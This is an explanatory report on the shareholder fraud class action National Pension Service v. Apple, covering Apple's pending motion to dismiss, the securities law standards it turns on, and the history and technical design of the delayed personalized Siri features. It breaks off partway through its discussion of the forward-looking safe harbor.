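# Apple's motion to dismiss the shareholder fraud suit over Siri's AI features

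## The lawsuit and what a motion to dismiss decides

In the proposed class action *National Pension Service v. Apple Inc.*, South Korea's National Pension Service is suing on behalf of people who bought Apple shares between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025. It alleges that Apple and five of its executives deceived those buyers about Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, and about Apple's compliance with a 2021 court order. Apple announced new artificial intelligence (AI) features for Siri in June 2024 and later delayed some of them. The court order, an injunction from a lawsuit by the game developer Epic Games, requires Apple to let US app developers direct users to payment options outside the App Store.

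On 25 February 2026, Apple and the executives asked Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss is a request to end a lawsuit at the start, on the ground that the complaint would not state a valid claim even if all its facts were true. Judge Wise has not ruled on the motion. She paused the case on 17 July 2026 until the Supreme Court decides a dispute about the injunction, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple cites paused securities fraud case in bid to halt Epic proceedings*. No later order had been made public by early December 2026.

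Jonathan Stempel's Reuters article *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* describes three of Apple's arguments. Apple said there was no proof that it knew, when it discussed AI in June 2024, that two advanced Siri features would take longer than expected. It said it had never given an assurance that its procedures for complying with the Epic injunction would be foolproof. And it accused the plaintiff of "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming securities fraud for temporary drops in the share price. These arguments concern the executives' state of mind, the falsity of Apple's statements and the cause of the investors' losses. Apple probably makes other arguments too, since a brief in a case of this size normally contains more than a short news report can cover.

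### The parties

The National Pension Service manages South Korea's National Pension Fund, which has about 22 million contributors and 7 million beneficiaries. Stempel describes it as the third largest pension fund in the world, with close to $1 trillion in assets. Its lawyers set out its case in Kessler Topaz's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which Apple has moved to dismiss. The class action is "proposed" because Judge Wise has not yet certified a class, which would allow one investor to litigate for all the others.

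Apple itself is the main defendant. The five individuals held these offices during the period in dispute:

- Tim Cook was chief executive and a director. He signed Apple's annual report for fiscal 2024, took analysts' questions on earnings calls and appeared in the keynote presentation of June 2024.
- Luca Maestri was chief financial officer until 1 January 2025. He signed the quarterly report of August 2024 and the annual report that followed.
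- Kevan Parekh succeeded Maestri on 1 January 2025 and signed the next quarterly report.
- Craig Federighi was senior vice president of software engineering and reported to Cook. In the keynote he unveiled Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its new set of AI features.
- Kelsey Peterson was senior director of AI and machine learning. She demonstrated the new Siri features in the same presentation.

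The two halves of the case therefore involve the five individuals to different degrees. Cook is central to both. Maestri and Parekh signed reports in which, according to the National Pension Service, Apple falsely claimed to obey the injunction. Federighi and Peterson presented Siri.

### From Tucker's suit to the complaint of January 2026

The investor Eric Tucker filed the first suit on 20 June 2025. Pomerantz LLP's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), filed on his behalf, dealt only with Siri. It alleged that Apple had misstated how long the new features would take, that they were therefore very unlikely to be ready for the iPhone 16, Apple's new model of autumn 2024, and that their absence would hurt sales. The proposed class covered buyers of any Apple security from 10 June 2024 to 9 June 2025. Apple had announced the features at its annual Worldwide Developers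 Conference (WWDC) on the first of those dates, and had no news of them at the next WWDC on the second.

Five weeks later, on 25 July 2025, the pension plan for police officers in Coral Springs, Florida, filed a second suit. BLB&G's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) kept Tucker's dates and the three executives he had named (Cook, Maestri and Parekh) but covered only common stock (ordinary shares). More importantly, it added a claim about the injunction in the Epic Games case. Apple had repeatedly told investors that it had put a plan in place to comply with the injunction, and the pension plan alleged that those statements were misleading. The pension plan could build on a ruling from 30 April 2025, in which the judge in the Epic Games case found Apple in willful violation of the injunction.

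Competing shareholder fraud suits are common, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA), which sets stricter rules for such suits, includes a procedure for choosing who will run the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), in an order in another securities case, called it a "simple three-step process". First, a notice of the earliest suit, its claims and its class period is published in a national business publication or on a wire service. Investors then have 60 days to ask the court to make them lead plaintiff. Next, the judge presumes that the role should go to the candidate with the largest financial stake who can also represent the class fairly. Finally, rivals can try to rebut that presumption. Congress wanted investors with large stakes to control these cases, rather than whichever shareholder sued first.

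The notice for Tucker's suit appeared on 20 June 2025, which set a deadline of 19 August for motions to become lead plaintiff. *City of Coral Springs Police Officers' Pension Plan v. Apple Inc*, a web page for investors from the plan's lawyers, BLB&G, explains that the Coral Springs suit did not change the deadline and that anyone who did nothing would remain a member of the proposed class. Candidates filed their motions on the last day, according to Kessler Topaz's *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action*. The court had chosen the National Pension Service by 28 January 2026, when the Service filed a complaint that identifies it as the "Court-appointed Lead Plaintiff".

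Tucker's own action drops out of sight after August 2025. Law360's *Tucker v. Apple Inc. et al* (2025), a page that tracks the case, lists no news coverage after the day of filing. The complaint of January 2026 carries the Coral Springs case number and not Tucker's. Kessler Topaz's *Apple, Inc.*, the firm's page on the current case, labels that document a "Consolidated Class Action Complaint", which suggests that the court merged the two suits. A merger would be the normal course when shareholders sue over the same events, but the page does not mention an order to that effect. The older name has survived in places: in July 2026 Apple's lawyers still cited the case as *City of Coral Springs Police Officers Pension Plan v. Apple Inc.*

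The claims and the class changed as follows:

| | Tucker | Coral Springs | National Pension Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 20 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
| Subject | Siri | Siri and the injunction | Siri and the injunction |
| Securities | All Apple securities | Common stock | Common stock |
| Class period | 10 June 2024 to 9 June 2025 | 10 June 2024 to 9 June 2025 | 3 May 2024 to 1 May 2025 |
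| Executives sued | Cook, Maestri, Parekh | Cook, Maestri, Parekh | Cook, Maestri, Parekh, Federighi, Peterson |
| Last event said to reveal the truth | WWDC, 9 June 2025 | WWDC, 9 June 2025 | Contempt order and earnings call, 30 April to 1 May 2025 |
| Length as filed | 36 pages | 23 pages | 217 pages |

The dates of the new class period are based more on the injunction than on Siri. The period starts on 3 May 2024, when Apple filed a quarterly report that the National Pension Service alleges misrepresented Apple's compliance with the injunction, and ends the day after the contempt order. People who first bought shares later in May 2025 are no longer in the class. People who bought between 3 May and 9 June 2024 have been added, but only the injunction claim can help them, because the earliest disputed Siri statement dates from 10 June. If Judge Wise dismissed the injunction claim and kept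 the Siri claim, the class period would probably have to start on 10 June.

The Siri claim has also changed in emphasis. Tucker's formal list of alleged deceptions begins with Apple misstating how long the work would take. The National Pension Service focuses more on what existed when Apple spoke, alleging that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" of the new Siri but advertised the technology as "Available now". This matters legally because the PSLRA gives some protection to predictions but none to false statements about the present.

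iPhone buyers sued Apple over the same Siri features in *Landsheft v. Apple*, which is also before Judge Wise. In May 2026 they asked the court to approve a $250 million settlement, according to Law360's *Landsheft v. Apple Inc* (2025). The shareholders' claims fall under a different body of law because they concern the price of Apple's shares rather than the phones customers bought.

### What the plaintiff has to allege

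The National Pension Service sues under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, the regulation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. Together they forbid deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Neither text mentions lawsuits by private investors. Judges inferred the right to sue, and over several decades the Supreme Court settled what such a plaintiff must show:

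1. The defendant made a false statement, or one that misled by leaving something out, about a matter important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Lawyers call such a matter "material".
2. The defendant acted with scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires: an intent to deceive, or deliberate recklessness about the truth.
3. The deception had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
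4. The investor relied on the deception.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The deception caused that loss. This link is loss causation.

The investor needs all six. There is no claim if the company said something untrue by honest mistake, or if the share price fell for reasons unrelated to a lie.

Few of Apple's shareholders can have read its quarterly reports or watched a developers' keynote, which would make reliance hard to prove in a class action. But in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance. It reasoned that in an efficient market a share's price reflects all important public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at the market price relies on that information indirectly. The National Pension Service invokes this presumption. Defendants usually challenge it later, when the judge decides whether to certify a class.

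One clause of Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements, and two others cover fraudulent schemes and practices. Kessler Topaz use both routes. They describe a "dual-pronged scheme" and discuss what Apple did and what it said in separate chapters. The distinction between statements and conduct can decide whether an individual is liable. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), it held that someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement can still be liable for taking part in a scheme. An executive who delivers lines in a company's keynote could fall under either ruling, depending on who controlled the script.

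The second count rests on Section 20(a) of the same Act, which makes people who control a violator liable for the violation. The plaintiff must show that someone, here most obviously Apple, violated Section 10(b), and that the defendant had actual power over the violator. In the federal courts of the western states, the plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant shared the intent to deceive. A defendant can escape liability by proving that he or she acted in good faith and did not bring about the violation.

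Only Cook, Maestri and Parekh face the Section 20(a) claim. They could be liable under it for any fraud by Apple even if the evidence of their own intent fell short, whereas Federighi and Peterson are liable only if they violated Section 10(b) themselves. If the judge finds no valid Section 10(b) claim against anyone, the Section 20(a) claim also fails.

### How the judge reads the complaint

In an ordinary civil case, the standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is fairly generous to the plaintiff. The judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and decides whether the claim is plausible. She disregards bare conclusions like "Apple committed fraud" and considers only factual allegations, such as what a particular executive said on a particular date and what an internal test showed that same day. She hears no witnesses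 and makes no finding about what happened.

Fraud claims must meet a stricter standard. A general rule of federal procedure requires a plaintiff alleging fraud to specify who said what, when and where, and why it was false. The PSLRA also requires the plaintiff to identify every allegedly misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. When an allegation rests on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff has no first-hand knowledge, the plaintiff must disclose the facts behind that belief. These requirements explain much of the complaint's growth from 36 pages to 217. Kessler Topaz sort the disputed statements under fifteen dated headings, six for the injunction and nine for Siri.

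The PSLRA departs furthest from ordinary practice on scienter, because it requires the complaint to contain facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of intent or deliberate recklessness. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the allegations together and compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The guilty explanation must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

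The National Pension Service alleges that executives promoted Siri features they knew Apple could not deliver on time. The judge might compare this with an innocent explanation, that Apple's engineers expected to finish within the year and were wrong. The claim survives if the two accounts seem equally convincing, but fails if honest over-optimism seems clearly more likely, even though fraud remains possible. The judge has to make this comparison for each defendant, since what Peterson knew about the software in June 2024 is little evidence of what Maestri knew.

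A plaintiff does not have to prove anything at this stage. Apple's reported argument that there is "no proof" of what it knew therefore has force only if it means that the facts in the complaint, taken as true, do not support a strong enough inference of knowledge.

Judge Wise may look beyond the complaint in limited ways. She can read documents the complaint relies on heavily, such as the full transcript of a presentation when the plaintiff quotes one sentence of it, and she can take notice of public records such as SEC filings. Defendants use these materials to put damaging quotations in context, but they may not use them to dispute the facts with their own evidence.

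### Why discovery waits

In discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In most civil cases it can begin while a motion to dismiss is pending. In shareholder fraud cases, the PSLRA stops it until the judge rules, unless a party needs particular material to preserve evidence or avoid undue harm. Both sides must keep their documents in the meantime. Congress paused discovery because it feared that investors would sue after any sharp fall in a share price, search the company's files for grounds, and extract a settlement from managers who wanted to avoid the expense.

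So a plaintiff has to show what executives were thinking before it can see their emails. The National Pension Service built its case from Apple's SEC filings, earnings call transcripts, analysts' reports, news stories, share price data, interviews with former employees and the public docket of the Epic Games lawsuit. It notes that only the defendants know many of the relevant facts, and it expects discovery to yield more evidence.

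The restriction hurts the Siri claim far more than the injunction claim. Much of what discovery might provide for the injunction claim is already available from the Epic Games case, because Apple had to produce internal documents, its executives testified under oath, and a judge made findings about what they had intended. No comparable record exists for Siri, so the National Pension Service relies largely on press reports of internal meetings, former employees and an inquiry by an advertising watchdog. The injunction claim has better evidence, but it now depends on the Supreme Court.

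### What a ruling could do

Kessler Topaz reports that briefing on the motion is complete, so the judge has Apple's motion, the plaintiff's opposition and Apple's reply. Once the pause ends, she can grant the motion, deny it, or grant it only in part. A partial dismissal is a real possibility because the two claims rest on different statements and largely on different evidence. She could also dismiss the claims against some of the executives and let the case against Apple continue.

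If the judge dismisses a claim "with leave to amend", the plaintiff may file a new complaint that tries to fix the faults she identified, and Apple may move to dismiss again. If she dismisses it without leave, the plaintiff can only appeal. Federal judges grant leave freely the first time, unless they see no way to fix the problem. The National Pension Service has filed only one complaint so far, so a first dismissal would probably not end the case.

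An earlier shareholder suit against Apple, over November 2018 statements about iPhone demand and the company's business in China, followed this course. According to the *Amended Stipulation of Settlement* in that case, the defendants moved to dismiss in December 2019. In June 2020 the court granted the motion in part and denied it in part, and three weeks later the shareholders filed a revised complaint. The court ruled on that motion in under six months, while Apple's present motion has been pending for more than nine.

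If the judge denied the motion, the case would proceed without any finding that Apple committed fraud. Apple would have to answer the allegations one by one, and discovery would begin. The National Pension Service would have to win class certification and then support with evidence the allegations the judge had assumed to be true. Apple could still ask for judgment before trial if that evidence were too weak.

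## The Siri features and why they were late

Siri began in 2011 as an assistant for short commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. At WWDC on 10 June 2024, Apple presented a version that would use information about its user's life and carry out multi-step tasks. According to the complaint, Peterson's main demonstration concerned a trip to the airport. She asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri took the flight details from an email and checked them against live tracking data. When she asked about lunch, Siri found the reservation in a text message. It also worked out how long it would take to get there.

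The personalized Siri was to have three new abilities:

- Personal context meant finding facts in the user's own messages, emails, photos, calendar and files, even when the user had forgotten where they were.
- Onscreen awareness meant understanding what the screen was showing. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card".
- Actions in and across apps meant operating other software for the user. In Peterson's example, Siri found a photo of a friend, enhanced it and put it into a note.

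Peterson first showed simpler improvements that would arrive with Apple Intelligence. Siri would follow a conversation better, accept typed requests and answer questions about Apple's products. She said the three more advanced abilities would come later, "over the course of the next year".

### How one request works

In June 2026, when the software was nearly finished, Federighi explained to reporters how it worked. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reproduces his talk. The underlying models had changed since 2024, but the components he described match the abilities Peterson had promised.

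Suppose a user's mother has texted to ask when they will meet at the airport. With her message open, the user says, "Tell her I'll be there when she lands." Siri would handle this roughly as follows:

1. Models on the phone turn the speech into text and examine the screen. The open message shows who "her" is.
2. A program called the System Orchestrator works out what the request needs. The phone's own models can handle a simple request, but for a harder one the orchestrator contacts larger models on servers. Apple calls this server system Private Cloud Compute and says that it never stores the user's data or lets anyone see it, including Apple.
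3. The orchestrator searches the Spotlight Semantic Index, which organizes the user's content by meaning. It can therefore find the mother's flight confirmation even if the email never uses the words "lands" or "mother".
4. Siri checks the flight number against live tracking data, because the email gives only the scheduled time.
5. The orchestrator turns to the App Toolbox, which gives it access to actions inside apps. It chooses the action for sending a text and fills in the recipient and the arrival time.

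Other companies' apps can take part if their developers use App Intents, Apple's framework for making an app's functions available to Siri.

A mistake at any step spoils the result. If reading the screen, finding the email and sending the text each worked nine times in ten, independently of one another, the whole request would succeed only about 73% of the time. Mistakes also do more harm than they do in a chatbot's answer, since Siri might send the wrong time to the wrong person.

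### Which features were late

All three abilities were late, although Apple speaks of two delayed features. Apple named personal context and the ability to act within and across apps in its statement of 7 March 2025, which appears in Daily Journal's *Hey Siri AI features delay brings putative class action*. Its lawyers named the same two in September 2025, when they asked Judge Wise to dismiss the iPhone buyers' suit. AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over Apple Intelligence Siri delays is nitpicking, Apple argues* (2025) lists them as "Personal Context Awareness and In-App Actions", and MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) lists the same two.

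Stempel's Reuters report on the motion to dismiss mentions "two advanced AI features" without naming them. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance*, which draws on that report, identifies them as personal context and onscreen awareness, but the motion more likely refers to the pair Apple had named twice before.

Onscreen awareness was nevertheless missing. Apple's press releases of October and December 2024 still described it as a future Siri feature. Heise online's *Apple software boss* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Apple was delivering only part of it, through a screenshot function that relied partly on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Apple may leave it out of the count because its best-known example, saving an address from a text message, ends with an action in an app.

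### What Apple released in the meantime

Apple announced the iPhone 16 on 9 September 2024 as "built for Apple Intelligence" and began selling it on 20 September. The phone's operating system, iOS 18, came out the same week without any Apple Intelligence features, which Apple added in later updates. The only iPhones that could run them were the iPhone 16 models and the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max.

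| Feature shown or announced in June 2024 | Release to the public |
|---|---|
| Writing Tools, which rewrite, proofread and summarize text | 28 October 2024 (iOS 18.1) |
| A more conversational Siri that accepts typed requests and answers questions about Apple's products | 28 October 2024 (iOS 18.1) |
| Image Playground and Genmoji, which create pictures and custom emoji | 11 December 2024 (iOS 18.2) |
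| ChatGPT inside Siri and Writing Tools | 11 December 2024 (iOS 18.2) |
| Personal context, onscreen awareness and actions in and across apps | 14 September 2026 (iOS 27) |

Apple says it had delivered more than 20 features by the end of 2024. Only two were missing, but that count doesn't reflect how much each feature mattered. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) put the released features in the "nice-to-have bucket" and observed that the delayed ones had caused the most excitement. The airport demonstration depended on abilities that no iPhone owner yet had.

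On 30 January 2025, Cook told analysts that the new Siri would be coming "over the next several months". On 7 March, Apple announced that the new Siri would take longer than expected. It withdrew a television advertisement for the personalized Siri the same day.

### Apple's explanation

*This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) reports an explanation that Federighi gave just after WWDC in June 2025. Apple had been working on two designs, which Federighi called V1 and V2. He said that V1 was working as the 2024 conference approached, and the videos in that year's keynote showed it. Apple had "high confidence" that it could release V1 by December 2024, or by spring if December proved too early.

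Engineers then spent months extending V1 to more app actions and improving its searches, but the results never became reliable enough. Federighi said Apple realized in the spring of 2025 that further work on V1 would not fix this, so it announced the delay and moved to V2. He described V2 as "a deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple had always intended to build eventually.

Federighi also said that V1 was "sort of half" of V2, and that V2 extended the new design across the whole of Siri. This suggests that V1 attached new components to an old assistant. This design would be prone to trouble with the requests Apple had advertised, because a task with several steps may have to pass between the new software and the old. Federighi did not go into that much detail.

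Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in March 2025, gave a somewhat different account in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *We tore it to the ground* (2026), he said that in 2025 Apple had a working version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", but it did not provide the experience his team wanted, so they "rebuilt Siri from the ground up". Federighi had told Ulanoff that V2 built on the work done for V1 and was not a fresh start.

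In both accounts, Apple tried to improve the old Siri and found the result inadequate. They differ on how much Apple threw away and on when the first version, V1, worked. V1 may have been a prototype in 2024 and closer to a product in 2025. Apple may also have replaced more of the software after Federighi's interview than he had expected, since it changed its underlying models in that period. If V1 worked in June 2024, that would undercut the shareholders' allegation that Apple barely had a prototype then.

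### The causes the plaintiff alleges

Federighi's account explains which design failed, but not why Apple, despite its money and engineers, was relying on it in 2024. Kessler Topaz traces the problem back several years. The press reports it relies on are mostly from Bloomberg and The Information and quote unnamed employees.

One alleged cause is Apple's preference for running AI on the device, which keeps personal data off company servers. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, need more storage and computing power for demanding tasks than a phone has. Apple therefore tried "long short-term memory" models, an older and lighter type of neural network that carries information forward as it processes a sequence. These models suit speech recognition and translation, but the airport request requires broader reasoning.

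The complaint probably exaggerates in saying that Apple insisted on keeping all processing on the device. Federighi made clear in his interview that Private Cloud Compute was part of Apple's plan by June 2024. The allegation fits the years before 2024 better than the period when Apple was promoting the new Siri.

Even after Apple accepted the use of servers, its engineers disagreed about how to divide the work. One group wanted a small model on the phone, nicknamed "Mini Mouse", for simple tasks and a large one in the cloud, "Mighty Mouse", for harder tasks. Others wanted a single large model for everything. The Siri team eventually chose the single model, which meant running Siri in the cloud. The Information reported that Apple announced the features before this dispute was settled.

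Apple's privacy rules allegedly caused another problem. Under what employees called the "black box" policy, even Apple's staff could not see customers' data. Other companies commonly train their models on examples of how people use their products. Apple's engineers could not do this, although they were building an assistant meant mainly to understand personal messages and files. They also could not replace Apple's models with better ones from other companies. The ChatGPT feature of December 2024 added an outside chatbot to Siri but left Apple's own models in place.

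The complaint also describes a shortage of chips. In early 2023, Apple owned about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train large models, and all of them were more than five years old. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each bought hundreds of thousands of advanced GPUs. John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, asked Cook for more. Cook agreed, but Maestri allegedly halved the order and told the team to use its existing chips more efficiently. The team then had to negotiate with Google for less capable chips.

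A shortage like this would slow any effort to build large models, but its link to the Siri delay is indirect. Maestri's alleged decision came more than a year before the WWDC announcement, and The Information reported in September 2023 that Apple had raised its AI spending to millions of dollars a day.

The remaining allegations concern management. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Federighi reportedly doubted that AI would become central to phones and computers and was reluctant to invest in it. One insider said that Apple Intelligence "wasn't even an idea" then. After trying the technology, Federighi wanted as many AI features as possible in iOS 18, which left less than two years to build them. Three senior search engineers left for Google in 2023. Employees called Siri a "hot potato" because Apple kept moving it between groups. They had argued since its launch about whether to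 keep patching it or start again, and Apple appears to have faced the same choice on a larger scale when it later moved from V1 to V2.

Kessler Topaz also interviewed a former senior engineer, whom they call FE-1. From about September 2024 to February 2025, FE-1 helped train and test the language model for Apple Intelligence. FE-1 said the team could not try the model on phones until December 2024 or January 2025, and that features which worked one day would fail the next. Bloomberg reported that Siri director Robby Walker said at a staff meeting in March 2025 that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. These accounts fit Federighi's description of a design that never became reliable.

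These problems help the National Pension Service only if the executives understood, while they were promoting Siri, that the schedule was unrealistic.

### New leadership and Google's models

Apple changed Siri's management within two weeks of announcing the delay. Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, took over the Siri team from Giannandrea, according to MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks* (2025). Cook had reportedly "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to turn research into products. Giannandrea stayed on for the time being to oversee AI research. In June 2025, Apple moved the expected release to 2026, and Federighi would not give a more exact date until V2 was good enough.

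The company then turned to Google, one of its main competitors in phones. On 12 January 2026, in a joint statement published by Google (2026), the two companies announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and that a more personalized Siri would follow that year. They disclosed neither the price nor the technical terms, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Bloomberg had already reported in March 2024, three months before Apple announced the new Siri, that Apple was discussing a license for Gemini.

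Apple explained in June 2026 what it uses from Google. Apple designed four of its five new models to run on its own chips. It trains them on proprietary data and refines them with the help of Gemini. This is a common way to pass some of a large model's ability on to a smaller one. The fifth and most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under the privacy protections of Private Cloud Compute. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Federighi as saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers".

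This arrangement gave Apple help from a stronger outside model and more computing power in the cloud, which was much of what its engineers had allegedly lacked. It therefore lends some support to the plaintiff's account of why Apple fell behind, but it is much weaker evidence of what the executives expected in June 2024.

### The release in 2026

The agreement with Google did not end the delays. Apple was expected to release the new Siri in spring 2026 with iOS 26.4. (Apple now numbers its systems by year, so iOS 26 followed iOS 18.) In February, Bloomberg reported that the features would miss that update and might slip to iOS 26.5 or iOS 27. Apple moved to dismiss the shareholder case that month, while the features were still unavailable.

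On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced the finished version as Siri AI, with personal context, onscreen awareness and actions across apps. Developers could test it immediately. After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026) reviewed it favorably in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, though one reviewer's experience cannot establish how reliable it is for everyone.

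Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026 as part of iOS 27, as *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice* (Pandey, 2026) reported that day. This was 27 months after Peterson's demonstration and about 15 months after the end of the year-long period in which she had said the features would arrive. Apple released the software in English as a beta, meaning it still regarded it as unfinished. Apple added more languages on 26 October, according to its newsroom. It had planned to start with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, as Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported in September.

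Apple left iPhones and iPads in the European Union out of the initial release, citing privacy and security. It also left out China, where it had not yet met regulatory requirements. As of 21 November 2026, Apple's newsroom listed no launch in either market among its recent announcements.

People who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 can use Siri AI where it is available, so they received the promised abilities about two years after buying the phone. They do not get the more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, because those features need Apple's most powerful on-device model, which requires an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or a later model of similar capability.

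## Whether the statements about Siri were false or legally protected

Apple missed its schedule for the personalized Siri, but the National Pension Service has to show that each statement was untrue or misleading when Apple made it. The law also protects some statements that turn out to be wrong, including many forecasts, sincere opinions, and praise too vague for an investor to rely on. Much therefore depends on how Judge Wise classifies each statement.

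Stempel's report on Apple's motion does not mention these protections, but Apple very probably invokes them, since defendants do so in nearly every shareholder fraud case. The National Pension Service has answered the most important one in advance.

### The challenged statements

Kessler Topaz lists the Siri statements under nine dates. The table gives the main statements and the legal category that seems to fit each best.

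| Date | Speaker | Place | Wording or content | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Federighi | WWDC keynote | "a big leap forward for Siri" | Sales talk |
| 10 June 2024 | Peterson | WWDC keynote | Siri "will take actions inside apps on your behalf" | Forecast |
| 10 June 2024 | Peterson | WWDC keynote | "it has awareness of your personal context" | Present fact, at least in form |
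| 10 June 2024 | Peterson | WWDC keynote | Filmed demonstrations, including the trip to the airport | Mixed |
| 10 June 2024 | Apple | Press release | Siri is "more natural, more contextually relevant, and more personal" | Sales talk with some fact |
| 10 June 2024 | Cook | Interview with the YouTube reviewer SuperSaf | "Apple Intelligence understands you and is relevant to you" | Sales talk with some fact |
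| 1 August 2024 | Cook | Earnings call | "another compelling reason for an upgrade" | Opinion |
| 1 August 2024 | Cook | Earnings call | "we're tracking to that", about the release schedule | Forecast |
| 9 September 2024 | Apple | iPhone 16 press releases | A system that "understands personal context" | Present fact |
| 9 September 2024 | Apple | iPhone 16 press releases | More features "later this year and in the months following" | Forecast |
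| 13 September 2024 | Apple | Advertisement with the actor Bella Ramsey | Siri supplies the name of a forgotten acquaintance; caption "More personal Siri" | Implied present fact |
| 20 September 2024 | Apple | Website | "Coming this fall", above images that included the new Siri | Forecast |
| 22 October 2024 | Federighi | Wall Street Journal interview | Siri will benefit "in stages over the coming year" | Mixed |
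| 28 October 2024 | Apple | Website | "Available now", above the same images | Present fact |
| 28 October 2024 | Apple | Press release | Siri "will become even more capable" in the months to come | Forecast |
| 31 October 2024 | Cook | Earnings call | "we're executing well" | Opinion or forecast |
| 30 January 2025 | Cook | Earnings call | The new Siri "will be coming over the next several months" | Forecast |

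The complaint's list of challenged statements leaves out some context that helps Apple. In Apple's transcript of the keynote, Peterson gives the one-year schedule in the sentence just before she describes the delayed features. The complaint quotes that sentence in its narrative but not in the list. The list also omits the first sentence of her remark about personal context, in which she describes the abilities as "coming to Siri". Judge Wise can read the whole transcript, where "it has awareness of your personal context" sounds less like a description of software that was working in June 2024.

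Some of the listed statements also cover features that Apple did deliver. In the June press release, Apple called Siri "more natural" in a paragraph about following a conversation and accepting typed requests. Apple released both features to the public in October 2024. The National Pension Service will have to separate these passages from those about the missing features.

### Statements about the present

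A statement of present fact gets no special protection. It is actionable if it was false, or literally true but materially misleading to investors.

The distinction between fact and hope decided much of an older case about Apple. In *In re Apple Computer Securities Litigation* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected investors' claims over Apple's optimism about its Lisa computer, largely because the press had already reported the risks. But it let investors pursue claims over a press release that described the Lisa's disk drive, nicknamed Twiggy, as extensively tested and reliable, because internal tests had revealed serious problems.

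In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the clause of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The National Pension Service alleges that Apple failed to disclose an internal dispute about the design of its AI models. Apple had no general duty to tell investors about an argument among engineers, so this omission matters only if Apple's words or films implied that it had settled the design.

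Apple (2024) announced on 10 June, in the present tense, that "Apple Intelligence understands personal context", and it repeated the claim in September. The National Pension Service treats this as a claim about Siri. In the keynote, however, another presenter used the same phrase for Image Playground, which was to suggest pictures based on a user's messages and which Apple released in December 2024. Apple can therefore argue that the phrase described the whole system and did not mean that every part of it, including Siri, could already use personal information. The argument is weaker for Cook's interview, because SuperSaf asked what set Apple's AI apart and Cook put personal context first.

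Apple's clearest claim of present fact was "Available now", which it placed at the top of its Apple Intelligence page on 28 October 2024, the day it released the first features. The images below showed Siri finding a friend's book recommendations and a relative's flight details, which Siri could not do for any customer. Further down, the page said that Siri "will be able to assist you like never before", and it also carried footnotes. A careful reader might not have been misled given those qualifications, but on a motion to dismiss the judge could reasonably infer that the heading was misleading.

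It is less certain that the heading misled investors. A false statement counts only if a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the total mix of information. Apple's press release that same day gave the correct information, placing the new Siri under the heading "Many More Features to Come". Three days later David Vogt, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked Cook about a rollout "staged over the next several quarters".

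Under this defense, called "truth on the market," a false statement can't inflate the share price if investors already know the facts. Judges are cautious about accepting it before trial. In *Provenz v. Miller* (1996), the Ninth Circuit required the true information to have reached the market with enough intensity and credibility to counterbalance the misleading impression. The National Pension Service can also reasonably reply that investors may have known the features were unreleased without knowing that, as it alleges, Apple barely had a working version. The heading "Available now" could have strengthened a belief that the software was nearly finished, even among readers who knew they couldn't use it yet. Still, the heading is probably weaker as a separate fraud claim than its plain falsity suggests.

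### Forecasts and the safe harbor

Congress created the safe harbor so that companies could discuss their plans without being sued whenever one failed. It covers "forward-looking" statements, which include management's plans for products and services. A release schedule for Siri fits that description.

A company can claim this protection by either of two main routes:

- Meaningful warnings: the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and accompanies it with cautionary statements that name important factors which could change the outcome.
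- No actual knowledge: the plaintiff fails to show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the company itself made the statement, the knowledge must belong to an executive officer who made or approved it.

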